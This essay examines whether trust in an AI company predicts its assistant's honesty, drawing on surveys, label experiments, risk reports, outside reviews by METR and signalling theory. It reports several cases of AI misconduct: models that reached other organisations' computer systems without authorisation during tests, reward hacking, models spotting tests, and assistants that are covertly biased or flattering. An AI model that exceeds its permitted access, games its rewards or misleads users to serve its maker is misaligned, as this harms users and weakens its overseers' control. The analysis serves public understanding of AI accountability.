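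People in the survey had more faith in AI's ability than in its safety. On average, 65 per cent agreed that AI systems were accurate and provided a helpful service, and 52 per cent that they were safe, secure and ethically sound. The gap appeared in both trusting and distrustful countries. In Egypt, 83 per cent thought AI was accurate and helpful and 72 per cent thought it was safe and secure, while in Finland the figures were about half and a third. "Safe and ethical" covers privacy, fairness and doing no harm, so it overlaps with benevolence, but a person could also think a system means well and still doubt its security.

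Gillespie and colleagues also asked how much confidence people had in different institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". This comes close to asking about a maker's benevolence, though towards the public rather than a particular user. Between 78 and 88 per cent had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations. For big technology companies, the figure was 64 per cent in advanced economies and 84 per cent in emerging ones. The corresponding figures were 60 and 75 per cent for commercial organisations such as banks and retailers, and 58 and 65 per cent for national governments.

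Confidence in big technology companies varied widely between countries. More than 90 per cent of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in them, compared with only 46 per cent in New Zealand. Many of these people use the same few companies' products. Local experience could explain some of the difference, but at least part of it probably comes from views people held before they used the products.

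People were more willing to trust AI in healthcare (52 per cent) than AI in general (45 per cent) or generative AI (44 per cent). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that this reflects the benefits of better diagnosis and people's high trust in medical professionals. Trust in medical professionals would be an example of proxy trust in a deploying organisation, although the survey can't separate its effect from that of the diagnostic benefits.

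The researchers fitted a statistical model to the whole survey to find out which beliefs best predicted trust in AI. The strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, combined the belief that existing rules make AI safe with confidence in the institutions that develop and use it. Expected benefits had a coefficient of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08. This fits the idea that people rely more on institutions than on what they know about AI. But because the survey asked about everything at once, the influence could run the other way, with people who already like AI assuming that somebody regulates it properly. Because the strongest predictor combined rules with institutions, the result also doesn't show whether people were relying on regulators or makers.

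People's views of regulation and institutions were more closely related to how much they said they trusted AI than to how often they said they used it. Trust had a correlation of 0.67 with the belief that regulation was adequate and 0.54 with confidence in institutions. For frequency of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.40.

Few respondents can have based their view of AI regulation on its content, since 83 per cent said they knew of no law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country. Yet an average of 43 per cent agreed with statements that the existing rules and safeguards were adequate. At least 26 per cent must therefore have approved of safeguards without knowing of any, even if everyone who knew of a rule also approved. They may have assumed that a modern state wouldn't leave such a technology unsupervised. That would be the kind of trust Knowles and Richards describe,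 but without the visible enforcement they think it should rest on.

In the same survey, 86 per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if they had the right to keep their data out of it, and 84 per cent if its accuracy were monitored. Assurance by an independent third party came last of eight measures, but 74 per cent still said it would help. People who say this may not respond to such assurance when they see it. Visitors to the legal-advice website were no more trusting when it displayed a third-party seal.

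### One model with two nationalities

Researchers can test whether people judge a system by its maker by changing what they believe about its origin while keeping the system the same. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues presented the fictional chatbot described earlier to 403 American participants as either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Participants rated their trust in it, then debated it for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. In both conditions the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

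The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations but did not lower functionality trust. The drop could reflect doubts about the chatbot's honesty, its good will or both, since people barely distinguished between the two in their ratings. People seem to have used the country of origin to judge the chatbot's intentions but not its skill.

The label did not measurably change what happened in the debate. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, by similar amounts under both labels. People conceded points to the two chatbots about equally often and, after the debate, rated them about equally objective. They insulted the chatbot or its origin in 10 of 1,209 messages, in about the same proportion for each label.

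So the label affected what people believed about the chatbot's character but apparently not how they responded to its arguments. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which people distrusted an adviser and followed it anyway. However, the study was powered to detect only fairly large differences in persuasion, of about 0.28 standard deviations between the labels. Even if each standard deviation of human-like trust made people 0.3 standard deviations easier to persuade, a substantial effect, the 0.26 difference in trust would have changed persuasion by only about 0.08, and the study would probably have missed it. The result is good evidence that Americans don't simply reject arguments from a Chinese chatbot, but weaker evidence that trust in a chatbot's character makes no difference.

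Liu and colleagues measured trust only before the conversation, so they don't know whether the gap persisted afterward. Three rounds with a polite, articulate chatbot may have closed it. The researchers also note that neither topic gave China an obvious interest in the outcome. A debate about Taiwan would have given China one, and a choice between three insurance policies would give the chatbot's owner one if the owner were one of the insurers.

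Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found in 2026 that a chatbot became less persuasive when people thought it had a partisan bias. Liu and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that Americans may feel more hostility towards the other party than towards China. Another difference is that people who expect partisan bias have a reason to doubt the particular arguments they hear, whereas a Chinese company might have no view on whether social media makes people stupid.

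In an unplanned analysis of people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more human-like trust in it changed their minds less. Liu and colleagues speculate that these people saw it as a sincere representative of a rival country, and so had more reason to resist it. The pattern appeared in only one of four groups, after the planned explanation had failed, and may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, people could believe a system is honest and benevolent but still question whose interests it serves.

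### What people want from an AI company

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) varied five facts about the maker, compared with one in the label experiment. In February 2024 they asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies by how much they trusted them. Each description had one statement about each of the five characteristics, and each statement came in a good, a middling and a poor version, making 243 possible companies. Every participant graded 40 of them, and the researchers treated the first 13 as practice.

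The table shows how much the good and middling versions added to a company's grade, compared with the poor one.

| Characteristic | Good version | Added | Middling version | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Fully explains how its technology works | 1.82 | Gives selective explanations | 0.87 |
| Benevolence | Envisions benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | 1.52 | Envisions benefits but ignores feedback | 0.69 |
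| Standards | Follows international industry standards | 0.62 | Follows national ones | 0.47 |
| Data | Trains on limited data designed for the task | 0.02 | Trains on a large amount of public data | 0.43 |
| Reliability | Works in a variety of complex environments | 0.14 | Works in certain complex environments | 0.12 |

Participants gave companies about 13 times as much credit for full explanations as for the highest level of reliability. Prissé and colleagues think people took adequate performance for granted. The wording of the reliability levels probably contributed too, since even the lowest level described technology that worked in standard environments. No participant rated a company whose products often failed, so the results don't show that people would overlook frequent failures.

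The researchers' measure of benevolence also differs from the one that matters to the insurance buyer. A company could have a vision of benefiting society, listen to its customers and still take commissions on the policies it recommends. The middling version suggests that a vision of public benefit was enough to earn some trust, even when the company ignored customer feedback.

Transparency and benevolence together raised the grade by more than the sum of their separate effects. Prissé and colleagues infer that people believe what a company says about its good intentions when its actions support it. Participants did not see any explanations of the technology, and nothing in the descriptions suggested that they would have understood them. Apparently, learning that the company explained its technology was enough. External standards also raised trust, but less than the company's own openness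 did, and it made little difference whether the standards were national or international. The effect of standards was smaller than Knowles and Richards might have hoped, but people grading a company can be expected to focus on the company.

Participants graded companies without using their products, so the study measured only belief. It also removed the main difficulty of judging a maker, because the researchers stated each company's characteristics as facts that participants had no reason to doubt. The insurance buyer would probably read the same sentences on the company's own website, and a company that ignored its customers could publish them too.

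## When is trust in the maker a good guide to the system?

The insurance buyer's opinion of a maker is a good guide to its assistant to the extent that the maker meets four conditions:

- *Knowledge*: the maker knows how its system behaves, including when someone would gain from misleading the user.
- *Control*: the maker can change that behaviour.
- *Interests*: the maker does better when the user gets good advice.
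- *Price*: the maker loses more than it gains by misleading people.

A heavy penalty can partly make up for a conflict of interest between a maker and its users, and a maker that shares its users' interests needs less policing. But neither penalties nor good intentions enable a company to ensure honest advice from a system it doesn't understand or can't correct.

### Good motives and bad assistants

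Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that a user has to consider the developer as well as the assistant. On their account, an assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with the user's values and interests. Alignment in this sense covers integrity and benevolence. To produce such an assistant, a developer needs the right motives and commitments, and also the competence to turn them into a working system.

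Two of their examples show different ways a developer can fail users. In one, a medical assistant learns from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses, and it gives persuasive but unsafe advice that its developer didn't want but lacked the knowledge or control to prevent. In the other, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that had paid for access. Both assistants would make confident recommendations in a friendly tone.

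Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three places. Some should come from the assistant's design, through testing and research on how people use it, and some from the developer's practices, such as internal review and monitoring after release. The rest should come from regulators, auditors and other outsiders, because commercial aims put pressure on a company's own procedures and the company may have good reasons to keep some of them secret. They all worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which build AI assistants, so they were arguing for outside checks on their own employer.

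Like Marsh, Manzini and colleagues think such evidence reduces the need for trust. But they expect that systems this complex will always leave some uncertainty, so the buyer would still have to trust somebody.

### Does the maker know how its system behaves?

A maker can learn things about its assistant that no user can, because it has records of huge numbers of conversations and can rerun one with a single detail changed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's fixed tests, monitoring during training and after release, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

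A maker that earns commissions can answer the insurance buyer's question fairly easily, so if it has never run a test, it has chosen not to know. It could move the commission from one policy to another and ask the assistant for 10,000 recommendations under each arrangement. This would almost certainly reveal a shift of even 3 percentage points in the assistant's choices.

Makers know less about rare behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, explains that the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.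 The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into released versions, so the incidents are weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant behaves. They are better evidence of how much the maker knows about its own systems. One happened in January, and the company learned of it seven months later, partly because an outsider was about to look. Similarly, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report on the dangers of its models, reports that a gap in the classifiers meant to catch dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons went unnoticed for eleven months.

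METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk while criticising the evidence for them. In March, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting contrary to what Anthropic intended, but found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this".

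Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

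So METR's agreement rested largely on facts other than the maker's proof of good behaviour. In March it gave weight to Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May it mentioned the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. These are sensible reasons to expect no catastrophe. They don't help the insurance buyer, because an assistant needs very little ability to misdescribe a policy exclusion, and nobody reports favouritism they haven't noticed.

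The limitations Anthropic admits are closer to her problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find than expected. An assistant that was honest about everything except its maker's products would be a mild case of the second. The maker could easily find this dishonesty if it thought to check what the assistant says about those products.

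### Can the maker control it?

Knowing about a fault is useful only if the maker can correct it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that researchers had no technical solution for controlling the most advanced ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

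The buyer's assistant almost certainly runs on a weaker model than these, and a company that holds back a model it can't control is doing what she would want. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. But reward hacking (cheating for a high score), one of the difficulties Mills describes, also affects ordinary assistants, and models get better at it as they become more capable. If an insurance assistant earned rewards for satisfied customers, it could learn to reassure them about their cover.

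Control may also be split between companies. Manzini and colleagues point out that the developer of a general-purpose model controls the model but can't anticipate every product that other companies build on it. Those companies may have no access to the underlying model. If the buyer's bank builds its assistant on another firm's model, the bank could correct its own instructions but not a bias from training, and the model's developer might never learn that the bank's instructions mention commissions. Each company could truthfully tell her that it had found nothing wrong with its own part.

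### Do the maker's interests match the user's?

A maker's interests matter more when it understands and controls its assistant, because it will then tend to get the assistant it wants. Manzini and colleagues note that developers have a commercial reason to satisfy users, who otherwise leave. That reason competes with others, depending on where the developer's money comes from.

| Source of income | What the maker gains from | How it can conflict with the user's interest |
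|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Renewals | Agreeable answers may keep more subscribers than frank ones |
| Advertising | Attention, and sales for advertisers | The maker gains from longer conversations and from advice that favours advertisers |
| Commission | Sales of particular products | The best-paying product may not be the best one |
| Sale of the company or its data | Whatever a purchaser will pay for | The user's confidences may pass to a company they never chose |

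A subscription looks like the safest arrangement for the buyer, because her monthly fee is the same whichever policy she picks, and long conversations use the maker's computing power without earning it anything extra. But a maker that depends on renewals has an interest in her satisfaction, and the experiments on flattery suggest that this isn't quite the same as her good.

Makers have adopted different policies on advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published in January 2026, OpenAI said it planned to test advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. The following month, Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would carry no advertisements. If OpenAI keeps its promise, an insurer's advertisement beneath an answer would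 be no more dangerous than one in a newspaper. Users can see that the advertisement is separate, but they can't see whether advertising influenced the answer. A company that carries no advertisements has one less reason to bias its answers.

Interests can also change when a company changes hands. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that officials had objected to selling the conversations. In December the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won the platform. The buyer would also get user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18, but the sale still needed a court's approval.

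Someone who told a Character.AI companion about their marriage in 2024 may have had good reasons to trust the company, but they couldn't have assessed a purchaser that would appear two years later. If a maker has a 5 per cent chance of changing hands each year, a made-up but plausible figure, it has a 40 per cent chance of changing hands within ten years. If the insurance buyer distrusts her assistant's new owner, she can switch to another assistant, but she can't take back what she told the old owner about her damp cellar.

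Less dramatic changes matter too. Anthropic gained many new shareholders when it became a listed company in November 2026. They may be content with its existing policies or press for more profit. Mills reports that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

### What does misleading people cost the maker?

A maker whose interests conflict with the user's may still behave well if the expected loss from being caught misleading people is greater than the gain. Suppose a biased assistant brings in an extra $40 for each of the 10,000 buyers it misleads, or $400,000 in total. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, misleading buyers is worthwhile unless the maker expects exposure to cost it more than $8 million. If the chance is 50 per cent, that figure falls to $800,000.

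A famous company could easily lose more than $8 million in damaged reputation and legal claims, so its size works in the buyer's favour. A small firm selling insurance through an assistant might have little reputation to lose and could close before anyone sued. The threat of a lawsuit also weakens as a company runs out of money, because someone who wins a lawsuit against a bankrupt firm has to share what is left with its other creditors. The penalty may also come too late. Manzini and colleagues mention the tobacco companies that misled customers about smoking, and many of those customers died before the companies paid anything.

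The calculation also shows that outside checks matter, because raising the chance of exposure from 5 to 50 per cent deters as much as making the penalty ten times as large. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set. The commitments are voluntary and concern safety, so an auditor could do the whole job well without checking whether an assistant favours certain insurers.

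METR's work with Anthropic gives some idea of what an outside check can do. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither. That month the company began a closer arrangement with METR. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, writes that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the risk analysis they published.

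An outside reviewer may be free to publish its conclusions but not all the evidence behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say what kinds of evidence were missing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learn that METR disagreed with Anthropic on something important, but they have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

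Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

An insurance buyer needs an informant who will find out what the maker would prefer to hide and tell her, even if the informant has no power over the maker. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but METR's record as an informant is better than he allows. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing to show METR its transcripts. Gyges's point about social ties is stronger, because friendship could make a reviewer slower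 to suspect deception and nothing in a published review would reveal that.

### Cheap and costly signals

A buyer who can't inspect the maker can still look for evidence in its conduct. Economists call an action a signal if it gives others information about a quality they can't observe. In Michael Spence's classic example, from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer who can't observe a worker's ability may learn something from a degree if getting one is harder for less able people. Expense alone doesn't make an action informative. An advertising campaign can cost millions and reveal nothing about honesty, because it costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one.

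Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that a maker means well. If 95 per cent of well-meaning makers publish a set of principles and 90 per cent of the others do too, seeing the principles should raise her confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose the maker lets outsiders inspect its commission records and promises refunds if they find bias. If 40 per cent of well-meaning makers would do this but only 5 per cent of the others, because the others would expect to pay refunds, her confidence should rise from 50 to 89 per cent.

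Published promises are usually weak evidence of a company's intentions at first. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of intended model behaviour around five values, including honesty and transparency, harm minimisation and care. Any company could publish such a list, and Manzini and colleagues cite the complaint that companies gain reputation at once by making commitments and suffer little for breaking them. But a detailed promise gives outsiders something to test. If a company states that its assistant won't mislead users by leaving things out, a consumer group can record and publish misleading omissions, which makes the promise riskier for a company that doesn't mean to keep it.

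Companies can also withdraw their promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute over Anthropic's conduct that was partly about this. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

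Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly signals, including supporting a Californian AI safety law, filtering biological information heavily, delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5 per cent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's steps were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced it to take several of them. A step that a company had to take is weaker evidence of its motives.

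Even a clear signal may not be about the quality a user needs to judge. A company that gives up revenue to keep people from making biological weapons has shown that it cares about preventing catastrophes. That is somewhat encouraging for the insurance buyer, but a company could do so sincerely and still train an assistant to be more agreeable than is good for her. She would have a better signal if the company gave up revenue to offer franker advice, for instance by releasing a less flattering model that users liked less.

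A maker's unwelcome admissions can also be informative. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from the August report, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents operate with access to sensitive resources. A company interested only in looking safe would have preferred to leave these out. The admissions are therefore evidence of candour, but also evidence against the maker's control of its systems. A buyer who hears only that the company is unusually open might trust the assistant more without knowing about the problems it disclosed.

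### Labels and seals

Most people will never read a risk report, but they may see a word or badge that sums one up. Dorsch and Deroy tested the effect of a single word in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025). They gave 478 people a text about guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them about scenarios in which AI helps people drive.

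The choice of word made no clear difference to how far people held the AI responsible, how confident they felt about using it or whether they intended to. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that such systems "care about our well-being". They weren't measurably more likely to say that the AI was competent, served their best interests or didn't abuse its advantage over them.

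The effect on perceived care is fairly solid, since it would remain statistically significant after correction for the eight questions in that part of the survey. However, the text about trustworthy AI said that it "should care about ethical norms", so people may partly have been repeating what they had read. Either way, they thought better of the AI's good will without learning anything about a particular system. Dorsch and Deroy suggest that developers could talk about reliability instead of trustworthiness without reducing acceptance.

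A certification label should carry more information than a word, because someone has checked something about the system. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The seals on the legal-advice website had no such effect, perhaps because visitors had many other things to look at. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about the system's performance.

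How people should respond to a label depends on who applies for it. Benjamin Edelman studied this in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), using a security company's ratings of websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. About 5.4 per cent of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a well-known privacy certifier, were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without one. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have taken the seal as a small warning.

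Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people it is least meant for. A dubious site has more reason to seek a seal because it gains much more from one than a site with a good name does. Careful checks would keep dubious sites out, but TRUSTe didn't check enough. The Better Business Bureau's seal, which had stricter requirements, didn't show this pattern.

An AI label could have the same problem if makers choose their certifier and the certifier earns a fee for each label. The insurance buyer should ask how many applicants fail, because if none do, a label shows only that the maker wanted one.

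### Whose word should she take?

The buyer may find that people who know more than she does disagree with each other. For example, the maker may call its assistant impartial, while a reviewer finds the evidence for this weak and a blogger thinks the reviewer is too close to the maker. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts.

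- *Their arguments*: The buyer can't assess a technical argument about training, but she can notice who answers objections and who ignores them. Amodei answered Calvin at length and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better. Skill in debate can be misleading, though, and a company with a good AI system has plenty of it.
- *Agreement from other experts*: Numbers help only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so that the hundredth follower adds nothing to the first. Ten reviewers who had all read only the maker's own report wouldn't be quite that bad, but they would share any mistake in it.
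- *Appraisals by experts on expertise*: Degrees, professional licences and accreditation fall under this heading. AI auditing has few established equivalents, so a buyer can't yet look for the letters after an auditor's name.
- *Interests and biases*: This is often the easiest kind for a novice to understand. The maker profits if she believes it. A reviewer may have friends at the company. The employees who spoke to Mills risked their jobs, and may own shares that would lose value if their employer stopped releasing models, so their warnings are harder to put down to self-interest.
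- *Track record*: The buyer can ask whether an expert's earlier statements turned out to be true.

Goldman was most hopeful about track records because novices can sometimes check an expert's claim later, even if they couldn't when it was made. Hardly anyone can verify an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens when predicted. The buyer will probably never be able to check her assistant this way, because she won't find out which of its omissions were deliberate.

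A user may know the track record of a system's maker. A company makes many statements about its products, money and mistakes, and courts, journalists and rival firms expose some of the false ones. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the unauthorised intrusions on a misconfiguration and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later revised that account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a security failure and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The letter counts against the company's record, though the correction partly counts in its favour. Both are better evidence of the company's honesty than its assistant's tone.

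A maker's track record of honesty is a good guide to its system only if it covers the subject at hand. A maker may have been truthful about security for years without ever having to tell customers something that would cost it a commission.

### Are imperfect stand-ins still better than a conversation?

On current evidence, no maker clearly meets all four conditions for the buyer's purposes. Makers could find out whether their assistants favour certain products, but they seldom publish tests of this. They don't fully control how their assistants behave, they share only some of the buyer's interests, and they are likely to suffer for misleading her only if somebody notices.

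Someone who relies on proxy trust could reply that judging the assistant by its conversations is worse. Under the rates assumed earlier, a hundred conversations without a visible problem should raise the buyer's confidence in its honesty only from 50 to about 55 per cent. A single fact about the maker would raise it to 60 per cent if that fact were 1.5 times as likely with an honest assistant as with a self-serving one. The fact that the maker earns no commission might well be that informative. It is also harder to change than a friendly tone, which the maker can produce by adding a line to the assistant's instructions.

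The reply is persuasive for facts about income and independent testing, but weaker for general reputation. A flawed stand-in can still be a better guide than a first impression, but it has to be better than no information. The reply therefore fails for a seal like TRUSTe's, because sites with the seal were, on average, less trustworthy than sites without it.

Researchers could test whether facts about the maker predict an assistant's favouritism better than impressions from talking to it. They would collect assistants from many makers and measure how much each one's recommendations changed when the commission changed. One group of people would talk to the assistants and rate their good will. Another would rate them using only facts about the makers, such as how they earn their money, who audits them and whether their past statements held up. The facts would be the better guide if the second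 group's ratings more accurately predicted the measured favouritism.

The number of makers would limit such a study more than the number of participants. With 20 assistants, an observed correlation of 0.4 between ratings and favouritism would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Only a handful of companies build leading models, but hundreds of banks, shops and insurers add their own instructions to them, and those firms often collect the commission. A third group of participants should get both the facts and the conversation, to test whether a few minutes of pleasant talk lead people to disregard what they know about the maker.
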